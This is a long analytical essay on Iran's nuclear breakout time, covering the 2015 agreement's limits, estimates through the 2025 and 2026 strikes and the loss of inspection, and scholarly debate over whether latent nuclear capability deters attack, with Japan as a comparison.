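The objection about reconnecting centrifuges held up best. FPRI noted that North Korea had undone similar measures faster than expected, and that specialists could not find a method that would delay Iran by more than six months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) says Iran would likely reinstall its stored IR-2ms in a breakout. The negotiators did use harsher methods in one case, at the Natanz pilot plant, where Iran had to remove the rotors from one group of IR-1s and inject epoxy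 resin into the pipes. Doing the same to the stored machines would have made the one-year figure much safer, but Iran had long refused to destroy any centrifuges.

The other weakness that mattered early was Iran's uranium stock. In 2016 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published Heinonen's warning that Iran already held more than 300 kg, as Russia had acknowledged. Iran might also store some of its uranium abroad while still owning it, as it had recently done with heavy water in Oman.

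Heinonen forecast that extra uranium would halve the breakout time within a few months. That looks too fast under the simple formula, in which each additional 100 kg shortens the breakout time by about 19 days. At 100 kg a month, halving it would take at least seven months. But his underlying point was sound, because the stock cap required Iran to keep getting rid of uranium that it was lawfully producing.

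### When the limits expired

By 16 January 2016, the IAEA had certified that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and eliminated 98% of its uranium stock, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The periods in the annex began on that date unless the annex specified otherwise.

| End of year | Date | What Iran could then do, or what ended |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | January 2024 | Make IR-6s and IR-8s without rotors, up to 200 of each a year |
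| 10 | January 2026 | Make complete IR-6s and IR-8s, and start replacing its IR-1s with better machines |
| 15 | January 2031 | Hold any amount of uranium, enrich it to any level and enrich at Fordow |
| 20 | January 2036 | Monitoring of rotating parts ends |
| 25 | January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium concentrate ends |

The pace of expansion between years 11 and 13 depended on a separate plan that Iran gave to the IAEA. Members of the US Congress could see it, but the public could not until the Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security used the plan to calculate Iran's capacity at the end of year 13. Iran would have 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, with a combined capacity of about 12,500 SWU a year, and one full group each of IR-6s and IR-8s. Total capacity would be about 14,600 SWU a year, roughly three times that of the 5,060 IR-1s.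 Dividing twelve months by three gave a breakout time of four months.

A year earlier, after talking to American and European officials, the institute had estimated the time at six months. It acknowledged that simple division might underestimate the time. Still, the plan contradicts the Arms Control Association's defence of the agreement, *Appendix D*. *Appendix D* states that the limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same. Secrecy had made it hard for outsiders to check such assurances.

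The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, written without access to the plan, estimated a breakout time of only ten weeks for year 13. That figure fits Iran running every IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuge it could have made since year 8. The plan allowed Iran to run only a small share of those machines by then, so four months is the better estimate for the plants in operation. Ten weeks might still be realistic if Iran had built the other machines and could start them quickly.

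The best-known forecast came from Obama. In *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (Iran Watch, 2015), he said that by years 13 to 15 advanced centrifuges might have shrunk breakout times "almost down to zero". Opponents repeated the remark for months. The State Department said that Obama had misspoken, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that the remark was unfortunately true. In August, however, Obama said that after 15 years breakout time would return to roughly its 2015 level, "a matter of months", according to Michigan Public's *Obama* (2015).

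The two answers may be closer than they sound, because Obama may not have meant "almost zero" literally. In the April interview, he also described the situation at the time as "almost no breakout period", although he put it at two to three months. Taken literally, "almost zero" was premature for years 13 to 15, because the cap on Iran's uranium stock still applied. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that with only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, Iran would need the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1s to break out in four weeks. With about 1,800 kg, it would need fewer than half as many.

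Breakout time would therefore have fallen sharply after year 15, when Iran could stockpile freely. The Bipartisan Policy Center expected a breakout time of less than three weeks after year 16. The former negotiator at Brookings expected about half a year until year 14 and a few weeks at some point between years 15 and 20. For year 15 itself, some contributors to the Belfer Center guide expected two to three months and others a few weeks.

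An Iranian nuclear official claimed in 2016 that Iran could reach an enrichment capacity of 100,000 SWU a year within 18 months, which Heinonen thought might be an exaggeration. This would have required 20,000 or more IR-2m centrifuges. The formula gives a breakout time of about six days at that capacity, assuming an ample stock of 3.67% enriched uranium.

Obama argued that the delay was valuable. The breakout time was already a few months, and he thought it worthwhile to extend it to a year for a long period, even if it then returned to where it started. By then Iran's government or its interests might have changed, and a future president would know more about the programme and still have every option. Comparison with having no agreement supports him because, as *Uranium* points out, an unconstrained Iran could have expanded its programme until its breakout time was a few weeks or even days,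 well before the agreement would have allowed it.

The critics compared the agreement with a longer or stricter one, which even the former negotiator at Brookings would have preferred. No one can know whether Iran would have accepted such terms. The former negotiator rejected the critics' assumption that Iran would build a weapon once it could, because it would still risk detection and attack. He thought monitoring would give the United States prompt warning, and that even a few weeks would probably be enough to intervene militarily.

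The Bipartisan Policy Center considered a breakout time under about a month dangerous because the agreement's process for resolving disputes could take 30 days. With a shorter breakout time, Iran could finish making the material for a bomb before the other parties had finished discussing the violation.

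## Iran's breakout time from 2018 to 2026

When President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement in May 2018, Iran was observing the agreement's limits and its official breakout time was about a year. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by March 2022 the American estimate was "as little as one week". The estimate stayed near that level until Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Since then, outsiders have had to guess at the inputs to the breakout calculation.

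### From a year to a week

The Congressional Research Service gives the official estimates for 2022 and 2025. The July 2024 estimate appears in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, by the former US intelligence analyst Eric Brewer.

| Date | Breakout time | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | About 12 months | US government |
| February 2020 | 3.1 to 4.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
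| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department |
| July 2024 | One to two weeks | Antony Blinken, then secretary of state |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

Breakout time fell mostly because Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium grew. With enough uranium enriched to 60%, even the centrifuges that the agreement allowed would have needed only about a week to produce the weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. Iran also installed many more centrifuges, and much better ones, but by then they shortened that time only slightly.

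Once breakout time had fallen to a week, it could hardly fall further, so it stopped reflecting the programme's growth. In the last quarter before the bombing, Iran produced about 185 kg of 60% uranium, roughly enough for four bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Brewer reports that breakout time also did not change when Iran diluted some of its 60% uranium in early 2024, after Western officials had warned it about the growing stock.

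### Why the old limits no longer gave a year

Before the strikes, State Department officials said that a return to the 2015 limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time, but to less than a year. Under those limits, Iran would have given up nearly all its enriched uranium and put its advanced centrifuges into storage, but it would have kept what it had learned by running them.

According to Albright and Burkhard, the official one-year estimate assumed that Iran would reinstall only its old IR-1 centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service cites Brewer, who judged in 2021 that Iran would probably have used less efficient centrifuges without the experience it gained later. After several years of operating IR-6s, Iran had no reason to use less efficient machines.

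*Disruption or Dismantlement*, a post-strike analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses expert estimates that Iran could install about 6.3 groups of centrifuges a month. If each group had 175 IR-6s with the output Goldston estimates, Iran could add enrichment capacity of about 5,700 SWU per year every month, which is more than the entire capacity the 2015 agreement let it operate.

Iran's engineers would still know how to run centrifuges even if Iran exported its uranium and dismantled the machines, so restoring the full year of breakout time would have required tighter limits than those of 2015. JINSA estimated that returning to the 2015 terms would produce a breakout time of 6.5 months, which suggests that the experience Iran had gained shortened the original year by nearly half.

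### Three years without a decision

From March 2022 to June 2025, Iran remained about a week from having enough material for a bomb. US intelligence still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

This is evidence against reading a short breakout time as a sign that a breakout is near, though it does not make the calculation wrong. Iran may have held back because its leaders did not want a bomb, or because they expected other governments to catch them. Inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants, and Brewer argues that Iran's leaders doubted an attempt would succeed because Israel and the United States could detect and disrupt it.

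Brief interruptions to inspection matter much more when breakout takes a week than when it takes a year. In April 2024, after firing missiles and drones at Israel, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, which is a seventh of a one-week breakout time.

By then the time needed to build the weapon, which breakout time does not include, mattered much more than the time needed to make the material. According to Brewer, US and Israeli intelligence detected signs from around March 2024 that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgy useful for a weapon. US officials did not think this amounted to a decision to build one, but said it could narrow the gaps in Iran's knowledge. In July 2024 the intelligence agencies stopped stating that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly exploring faster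 routes to a crude bomb.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined about a week later. Both argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*).

How close Iran was to a bomb depended on whether the endpoint was enough uranium, a crude device or a deliverable weapon. CSIS reports that American analysts estimated Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reportedly thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the attack, he said Iran might produce a weapon within months or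 might take a year.

When Iran's breakout time shrank to a week, some officials concluded that they could not safely wait for a breakout to begin. A short breakout time can therefore be an argument for attacking. Breakout time was one reason for Israel's attack, and Brewer considers Iran's expanded weapon research a key factor in the decision.

The Arms Control Association doubts that the threat was imminent, partly because Israel did not hit Fordow in its first strikes, although Iran made about nine-tenths of its 60% enriched uranium there. That is weak evidence, because the association also says that Israel had no weapon able to destroy the plant. The United States later hit Fordow with 12 of its largest conventional bombs.

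The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

But the uranium probably survived. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Some of it was in tunnels at Esfahan. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that these were too deep for any American bomb, so US forces attacked the entrances instead. Iran had told the IAEA that it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the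 agency's head, took this to mean that Iran had moved some of it.

Destroying centrifuges does much less to prevent breakout if a stock of uranium enriched to 60% survives. Destroying 99% of Iran's centrifuges would not have been enough if Iran could still reach the stock and had a single group of 175 IR-6s elsewhere.

### Estimates without inspectors

In the weeks after the strikes, official estimates of the setback to Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to "many years". The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects several of them. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated months in a leaked early assessment, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said Iran would need years to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan. Israel's atomic energy commission said the strikes had set back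 Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons by many years.

Not all of these estimates measured the same thing. Gabbard's was about three large sites, which Iran does not need to rebuild to make one bomb. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that two independent experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, thought Iran could still build a weapon in a year.

CSIS calculated the time to a bomb's worth of material in two scenarios. Both assume that Iran had thousands of centrifuges hidden elsewhere.

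| Step | Iran keeps its stock | Iran loses its 20% and 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild enrichment capacity | No time allowed | 6 to 12 months |
| Install the machines | About 6 weeks | 10 to 12 weeks |
| Enrich one bomb's worth | 5 to 10 days | 1 to 2 months |
| CSIS's total | 1 to 3 months | At least 6 to 12 months |

The steps in the second scenario would take at least nine months if done one after another, so the six-month figure is possible only if some of them overlap. The Arms Control Association also describes a worse case, in which breakout would take only weeks because Iran had already installed advanced centrifuges at a small secret site and moved 60% enriched uranium there.

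Before the strikes, analysts argued about the output of a centrifuge or the uranium left in the tails, which could change a breakout estimate by a factor of about two. After the strikes, nobody was counting Iran's uranium or centrifuges. The same formula could then give anything from weeks to a year, depending on whether Iran could reach its uranium and how many centrifuges it had left.

Part of this gap predated the bombing. In February 2021, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. After that, they could count centrifuges only once Iran had installed them, and Iran could make them faster than it installed them. The agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, and in July an Iranian law barred cooperation until Iran had security guarantees for its sites and scientists.

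The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. In June 2026, after about a year without such checks, the agency reported that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The agency also could not say whether Iran had stopped enriching.

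### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran held three rounds of talks in February 2026. Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and not to accumulate enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026). It reportedly wanted to run 30 groups of IR-6 centrifuges after the pause. By Goldston's figure for their output, these would have had more than five times the capacity that the 2015 agreement allowed and could have enriched enough natural uranium for a bomb in about two months.

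The United States reportedly proposed a longer pause followed by a "token" programme, but Trump said on 27 February that he wanted no enrichment at all. A ban would have made a one-year breakout target unnecessary, and any enrichment plant would have been a clear violation, as under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the war, found no evidence that Iran was enriching uranium or digging up its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Gabbard's testimony in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment supports the first of these findings.

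Iran was therefore further from a weapon in February 2026 than in June 2025, but it was still attacked, partly for other reasons. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists Iran's missiles, navy and allied armed groups among the stated targets, along with a hope for regime change, and notes that the 2025 strikes had left few important nuclear targets.

The first day's strikes killed Khamenei. Earlier judgments that Iran had not decided to build a bomb had depended heavily on what he would authorise, so they are much less useful for predicting what his successors will do. In *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, Bunn (2026) expects the war to leave a weaker government that is more determined to have nuclear weapons. He also argues that decades of work by thousands of people have given Iran material, equipment and expertise that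 bombing can't fully remove.

### Two estimates from spring 2026

By early May, a truce had largely halted the fighting, and two assessments of Iran's remaining capability had appeared. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports the conclusions of US intelligence agencies, as described by anonymous sources. Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* summarises the other assessment, a report by the Institute for Science and International Security.

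| | US intelligence | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 3 to 6 months to a weapon | Under 6 months, with a high chance of success |
| Spring 2026 | 9 months to a year | Low chance of success even within one to two years |
| Effect of the 2026 war | No change | A major setback to weapon work |
| The 60% uranium | About 440 kg, whereabouts unverified | Mostly in tunnels near Esfahan and Natanz |

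The first estimate is a length of time and the second is a probability, so they disagree less than they seem to. Suppose an Iranian bomb project would take nine months if every step worked, but had only a one-in-four chance of success. Then it would be correct to say both that Iran could have a bomb in nine months and that it would probably fail. A range of completion times, like the one from the Texas A&M simulation, avoids this confusion.

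Experts also disagree about how much the 2026 strikes set back Iran's weapon work. The strikes did little new damage to enrichment plants but hit several places that Israel or the institute links to building a weapon. According to the Jerusalem Post, these included a site suspected of working on weapon cores, a fortified explosives facility at the Parchin military complex, and universities. The institute thinks the loss of buildings, equipment and specialists greatly reduced Iran's chances of building a weapon, and that the American estimate doesn't fit the visible destruction. Brewer was not surprised that the American estimate had stayed the same, because Iran apparently still had all its nuclear material and US strikes had not focused on nuclear targets.

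David Albright, who runs the institute, accepts that bombing can't destroy knowledge but says that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". His claim about know-how is more plausible for weapon work than for enrichment. Thousands of people helped build Iran's enrichment programme, whereas a few specialists may hold most of the practical skill needed to make a bomb work. Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025 alone.

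Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from asking different questions and from the dispute over weapon work, which inspectors could not settle by counting uranium. Missing inspection data makes both estimates less certain but explains little of the difference. The institute also thinks that most of the uranium survived, so its more optimistic conclusion does not depend on the stock being gone. Learning where the uranium was could still change either estimate a great deal. In CSIS's scenarios, losing the more highly enriched stock adds five to nine months, nearly as much as the whole American estimate.

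### Cutting a capacity that nobody can count

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Draft language reported in AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

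Dilution would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not to a year. If Iran had diluted all 440.9 kg of its 60% uranium to 3.67%, it would have had eight or nine tonnes, around forty times the 2015 agreement's cap. With that much feed, the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed by the agreement would have needed about four months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and more advanced centrifuges would have needed less time. For a longer breakout time, Iran would also have had to export most of the diluted uranium or accept a much lower limit on centrifuges.

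The inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspections there would first require an agreed protocol for wartime conditions, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

In early October the US vice president, JD Vance, said that Iran had to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war. He wanted Iran to reduce its existing capacity and would not accept a promise of later cuts, according to Xinhua's *万斯：伊朗须“实质性”削减铀浓缩能力才能结束战事* (2026). Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether this was a retreat from the demand for zero enrichment or a first step towards it.

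Nobody outside Iran could have measured such a cut. In 2015, negotiators could start from the inspectors' count of installed centrifuges. By October 2026, the known plants were in ruins and the number of surviving machines was unknown. The IAEA did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Esfahan. If Iran had handed over a thousand centrifuges, outsiders could not have known whether that was most of its capacity or a small part.

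In mid-November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. According to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Gharibabadi also suggested that requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. The accusation is convenient for Iran, but a list of what survived would indeed be useful to anyone planning another attack. The article found no verified evidence that Iran had used the lack of inspections to move closer to a bomb.

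The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on 19 November that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. On 29 November Eslami repeated that the agency could not demand access to the attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks. He said that Iran did not object in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere, according to *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026). The Arms Control Association warned in 2025 that even with full access, inspectors would find it hard to tell what the bombs had destroyed from what Iran had moved.

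## What latent capability does for and to a country

Political scientists have tried to establish whether latency protects a country, endangers it or has little effect, and their results conflict. Iran and Japan have also fared differently. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, said in 2005 that attacking Iran "would be foolhardy" once it had mastered the fuel cycle, but Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. Japan could have made a bomb's worth of material at least as quickly as Iran, and no country has bombed its plants.

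### Deterrence without a bomb

Deterrence means dissuading another government from an action by making it expect unwelcome consequences. That government must believe that the defender could impose these consequences and might do so, and that it will avoid them if it holds back. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of *Influence without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) argues that a country without a bomb can sometimes meet these requirements, and describes three ways to do so.

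| Route | The threat | When the cost would fall | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | To build a bomb | Months or years later | Spain towards the United States, 1973 |
| Delayed attack | To build a bomb during a war and use it | Days to years later | Japan towards China or North Korea |
| Doubt | That the country may already have a bomb | Possibly at once | North Korea towards the United States, 1994 |

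In deterrence by proliferation, a country threatens to punish others simply by acquiring nuclear weapons. Before joining NATO, Spain shared a study with Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, indicating that it could build a weapon quickly. Fuhrmann interprets this as a message that the United States should do more to protect Spain. In 1977, a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned explicitly that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if it were attacked. Such threats can work because other governments dislike the spread of nuclear weapons, which limits their own military options and adds to the risk of accidents.

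Deterrence by doubt depends on poor information. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50-50 chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs, and that estimate may have made some American officials more cautious during the 1994 crisis.

The delay before a bomb is ready is a serious weakness in all of this. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to consider a bomb that does not exist yet, or may expect to win the war or destroy the plants first. People also give less weight to harm in the distant future. This matters most for deterrence by proliferation, and less for the threat of a nuclear strike, which would be terrible even a year later. Carrying out a threat to build a bomb would also take money, bring sanctions and damage relations with other countries, so others may not believe it. And the threat can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted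 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

Fuhrmann's theory therefore sets three conditions for success. One is that the country has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its adversaries know about. Such a plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb and, because it is costly, shows that the country is serious about keeping the option open. In the early 1980s Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme and worried other governments.

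The stakes must also be high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody would have believed that Japan might build a bomb in response.

The remaining condition is restraint. Other states must believe that the country will not build nuclear weapons if they leave it alone, since otherwise they have no reason to hold back. A government can make this more believable by accepting inspections and by avoiding work on explosives or a test site. But the restraint that strengthens deterrence by proliferation also weakens deterrence by doubt, because the more convincing it is, the less others will suspect that the country already has a bomb.

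The strikes on Iran in June 2025 count against one part of this theory. Fuhrmann had argued that an advanced programme is harder to attack because its plants are numerous and dispersed, its equipment can be moved, and bombing a working plant may spread radioactive material. He argued that once enrichment plants are running, the drawbacks of attacking them may outweigh the benefits. But Israel and the United States attacked three running plants. The strikes fit better with the claim that an advanced programme is hard to eliminate, since most of Iran's uranium probably survived.

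### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann tested the theory with the record of enrichment and reprocessing plants, sorting programmes by their political aims. A programme counts as unrestrained if the leadership has decided to build the bomb, gives the work high priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to turn back. All other programmes count as restrained, including those whose leaders have shown some interest in a bomb.

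Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, the book's statistical chapter, examines what happened to four things after a country became latent: fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of US troops. In a talk about the book, Fuhrmann (2024) explained the test on preferences. It uses pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 and measures how similarly the two voted at the United Nations. Matching and weighting make the comparison pairs as similar as possible to the pairs in which one rival acquired a plant. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

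Effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A is the voting similarity of pairs in which one country became latent, B is the voting similarity of the comparison pairs, and 1 and 2 mean before and after. If similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.60 in the first group and from 0.50 to 0.55 in the second, the estimated effect would be 0.05, because half of the first group's rise would probably have happened anyway.

| Outcome after a country becomes latent | Restrained programme | Unrestrained programme |
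|---|---|---|
| Voting similarity with a rival | 8 to 12% higher, for at least six years | 10 to 32% lower |
| International crises | Fewer | No reliable reduction |
| Rival's own weapons effort | Less likely | Arms racing |

American allies with restrained programmes also received more US troops after a short delay. Laboratory-scale work helps a country's position, but much less than a plant that could make enough material for a bomb.

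These results support the theory, with some large reservations. How countries vote at the United Nations is very different from how they decide whether to attack. Restraint may be partly a result of good relations as well as a cause, because a government whose rival is becoming friendlier has less reason to race for a bomb. Comparing changes over time controls for lasting differences between pairs of countries, but it can't fully rule out the effect of a thaw in relations that began at about the same time as the plant.

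Fuhrmann also acknowledges that the theory is about what rivals believe, while the data record what the latent country was doing. Even officials of one government often disagree about another's intentions. Fuhrmann came to regard the statistics as secondary to the book's 20 case studies. Michaela Dodge, who reviewed the book for National Institute Press (2025), similarly thought that the statistics leave out what one needs to understand a country's motives, and that the case studies only partly make up for this.

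### The opposite finding

*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Mehta and Whitlark expected that after the 2015 agreement, latency would be more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than help them. Events since then fit that forecast well, though Iran's missiles and allied armed groups also gave its enemies reasons to attack.

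The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann separates restrained from unrestrained programmes and finds trouble mainly in the second group. An average over all latent countries can hide that difference. In 2019, Whitlark and Mehta counted 32 countries that had ever been latent. Only five had purely civil programmes, another 17 had a weapons programme at some point, and the other ten built weapons, so findings about latent countries in general mostly describe countries that at some time wanted a bomb.

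Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Whitlark and Mehta find that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity lead countries to seek latency, and that energy needs generally do not. A country with a dangerous rival is therefore more likely to build the plants, and also more likely to face threats whether or not it builds them. Unless researchers fully account for this, they will attribute to latency some of the hostility that led the country to seek it.

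Fuhrmann's division is more informative than a single average, but it depends on judging motives, which the researchers disagree about. Whitlark and Mehta list Spain among the five countries that never had a weapons programme. Fuhrmann presents Spain as a hedger that used its nuclear capacity to put pressure on the United States, and cites a Spanish newspaper report that officials saw this capacity as a deterrent against countries in North Africa. Both descriptions can be true, since a country can keep the option open without starting a weapons programme, but they suggest different meanings of "civil".

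Latency can also bring cooperation. In another study, with Eleonora Mattiacci, Whitlark and Mehta found that the United States was more likely to make cooperative offers to latent countries whose programmes were in the open. Japan, for instance, received substantial American military and economic assistance after 1972. The latent countries may be less inclined to cooperate in return, perhaps because they suspect the offers are meant to restrain them. In preliminary work with two other colleagues, Whitlark and Mehta found no clear sign that sanctions, diplomacy or military force make countries give up latency. If that holds, pressure may seriously harm a latent country without removing the capability.

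### When the threat wins concessions

Countries also use latency to get something new from another government, which political scientists call compellence. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that there is a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much for winning concessions from the United States. A country that is many years from a bomb has little to bargain with. When a country is on the verge of one, others may see the bomb as inevitable and doubt any promise to stop. A treaty could signal restraint, but in Volpe's view a convincing signal demands too much of a country once it has produced fissile material. Volpe developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*.

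Fuhrmann agrees that reassurance matters but thinks that being closer to a bomb is generally better. The United States tends to station more troops with allies as their capabilities mature, which Fuhrmann reads as an attempt to keep them from going further. He and Volpe disagree about whether a country that is very close to a bomb can still convince others that it will stop. Japan's history suggests that it can, but Iran's suggests that this is hard for a government that others already distrust. So Volpe's upper limit probably depends on the country as well as its technology.

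During the Cold War, West Germany bargained hard with the United States over what it would get for giving up the nuclear option. Fuhrmann rates Germany and the Netherlands as the best placed NATO members today, because both run large enrichment or reprocessing plants and neither appears to be racing for a bomb. South Korea is in a weaker position, with only laboratory-scale experience of enrichment and reprocessing. Poland's prospects are bleak because it has no such plants, although its prime minister spoke in March 2025 of pursuing "opportunities related to nuclear weapons".

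All of these threats work only if the United States objects to the country building a bomb. President Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of a Japanese bomb, and if that became American policy, threatening to build one would no longer win anything from Washington.

### A slippery concept

Christopher Ford, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department in the first Trump administration, accepts that latency has some deterrent effect. In his speech *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) cited President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites as an example. Israel struck the sites six months later, after Biden had left office, so if latency did deter the United States in 2024, the effect did not last.

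Ford mainly doubts the concept of latency itself, because in principle almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it wanted one badly enough. Some latency is therefore normal in the modern world, and calling a country latent does little to help officials decide whom to worry about. Counting plants gives a usable dividing line, but it doesn't answer Ford's objection that the importance of being close to a bomb varies with the country and the period. When the superpowers had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them, another country's ability to build a few mattered much less than it does now. Each superpower also had the means and the motive to restrain its own allies.

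Dodge raises a narrower problem with deterrence by doubt. If an existing weapon deters an attacker, the programme is no longer latent. This is only partly right, because an attacker can suspect a weapon that doesn't exist. American commanders worried about an Iraqi bomb in 1991, when Iraq had none. But Dodge is right that historians need to know what leaders believed about a programme, and when, before they can credit latency with the result. Much of that evidence is still in closed archives.

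Iran is an unusually clear test because Fuhrmann assessed its position in April 2025, two months before the first strikes. He judged that Iran had the technology but lacked a reputation for restraint. This exposed it to attack, because American and Israeli officials who thought it was determined to build a bomb had little reason to hold back. Iran could still deter them through delayed attack or doubt if it convinced them that its capability would survive a first strike. Much of the capability did survive, but it did not deter the attackers.

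Fuhrmann's August 2026 reassessment, *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, calls the path for countries seeking leverage through latent capability "rocky and uncertain". It keeps the same three conditions and still names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed. The theory is consistent with what happened to Iran, but the restraint condition makes it hard to refute, because after any attack one can say that the victim had failed to reassure the attacker. The April 2025 assessment is better evidence than an explanation of that kind because it identified the weakness in advance.

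### Why Japan causes little alarm

In the mid-2020s Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with just under 9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. At 8 kg for a significant quantity, the plutonium in Japan alone was enough for more than 1,000 bombs. By comparison, Iran's 60% enriched uranium in June 2025 was enough for ten, and only after further enrichment. Japan has also been building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho since 1993, designed to separate around 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, but its completion has been repeatedly delayed. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Japan could have at least a crude device within a year.

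Inspection is one explanation for the lack of alarm. Japan accepts IAEA inspection of its nuclear plants, and according to Fuhrmann no credible analyst thinks it has a secret weapon. Yet inspection cannot guarantee much warning, because a prepared country could turn separated plutonium into weapon parts before inspectors were due to notice the loss. A long record of Japan keeping its promises is evidence about its intentions, but it doesn't change how quickly Japan could use its plutonium. Iran also accepted inspection, under a 2015 agreement with stricter terms than the treaty's, but critics of the agreement remained unconvinced.

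Another explanation is the American alliance, which protects Japan without a bomb and gives it a great deal to lose by building one. Fuhrmann considers American protection a major reason why Japan, South Korea and West Germany never built nuclear weapons. But being an ally does not guarantee tolerance. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted to warn it that the whole range of its security and political ties with the United States was at stake. Brazil depends much less on American protection than Japan does, yet its uranium enrichment also causes little alarm today. An alliance probably helps, mostly by giving the protector influence, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient for tolerance.

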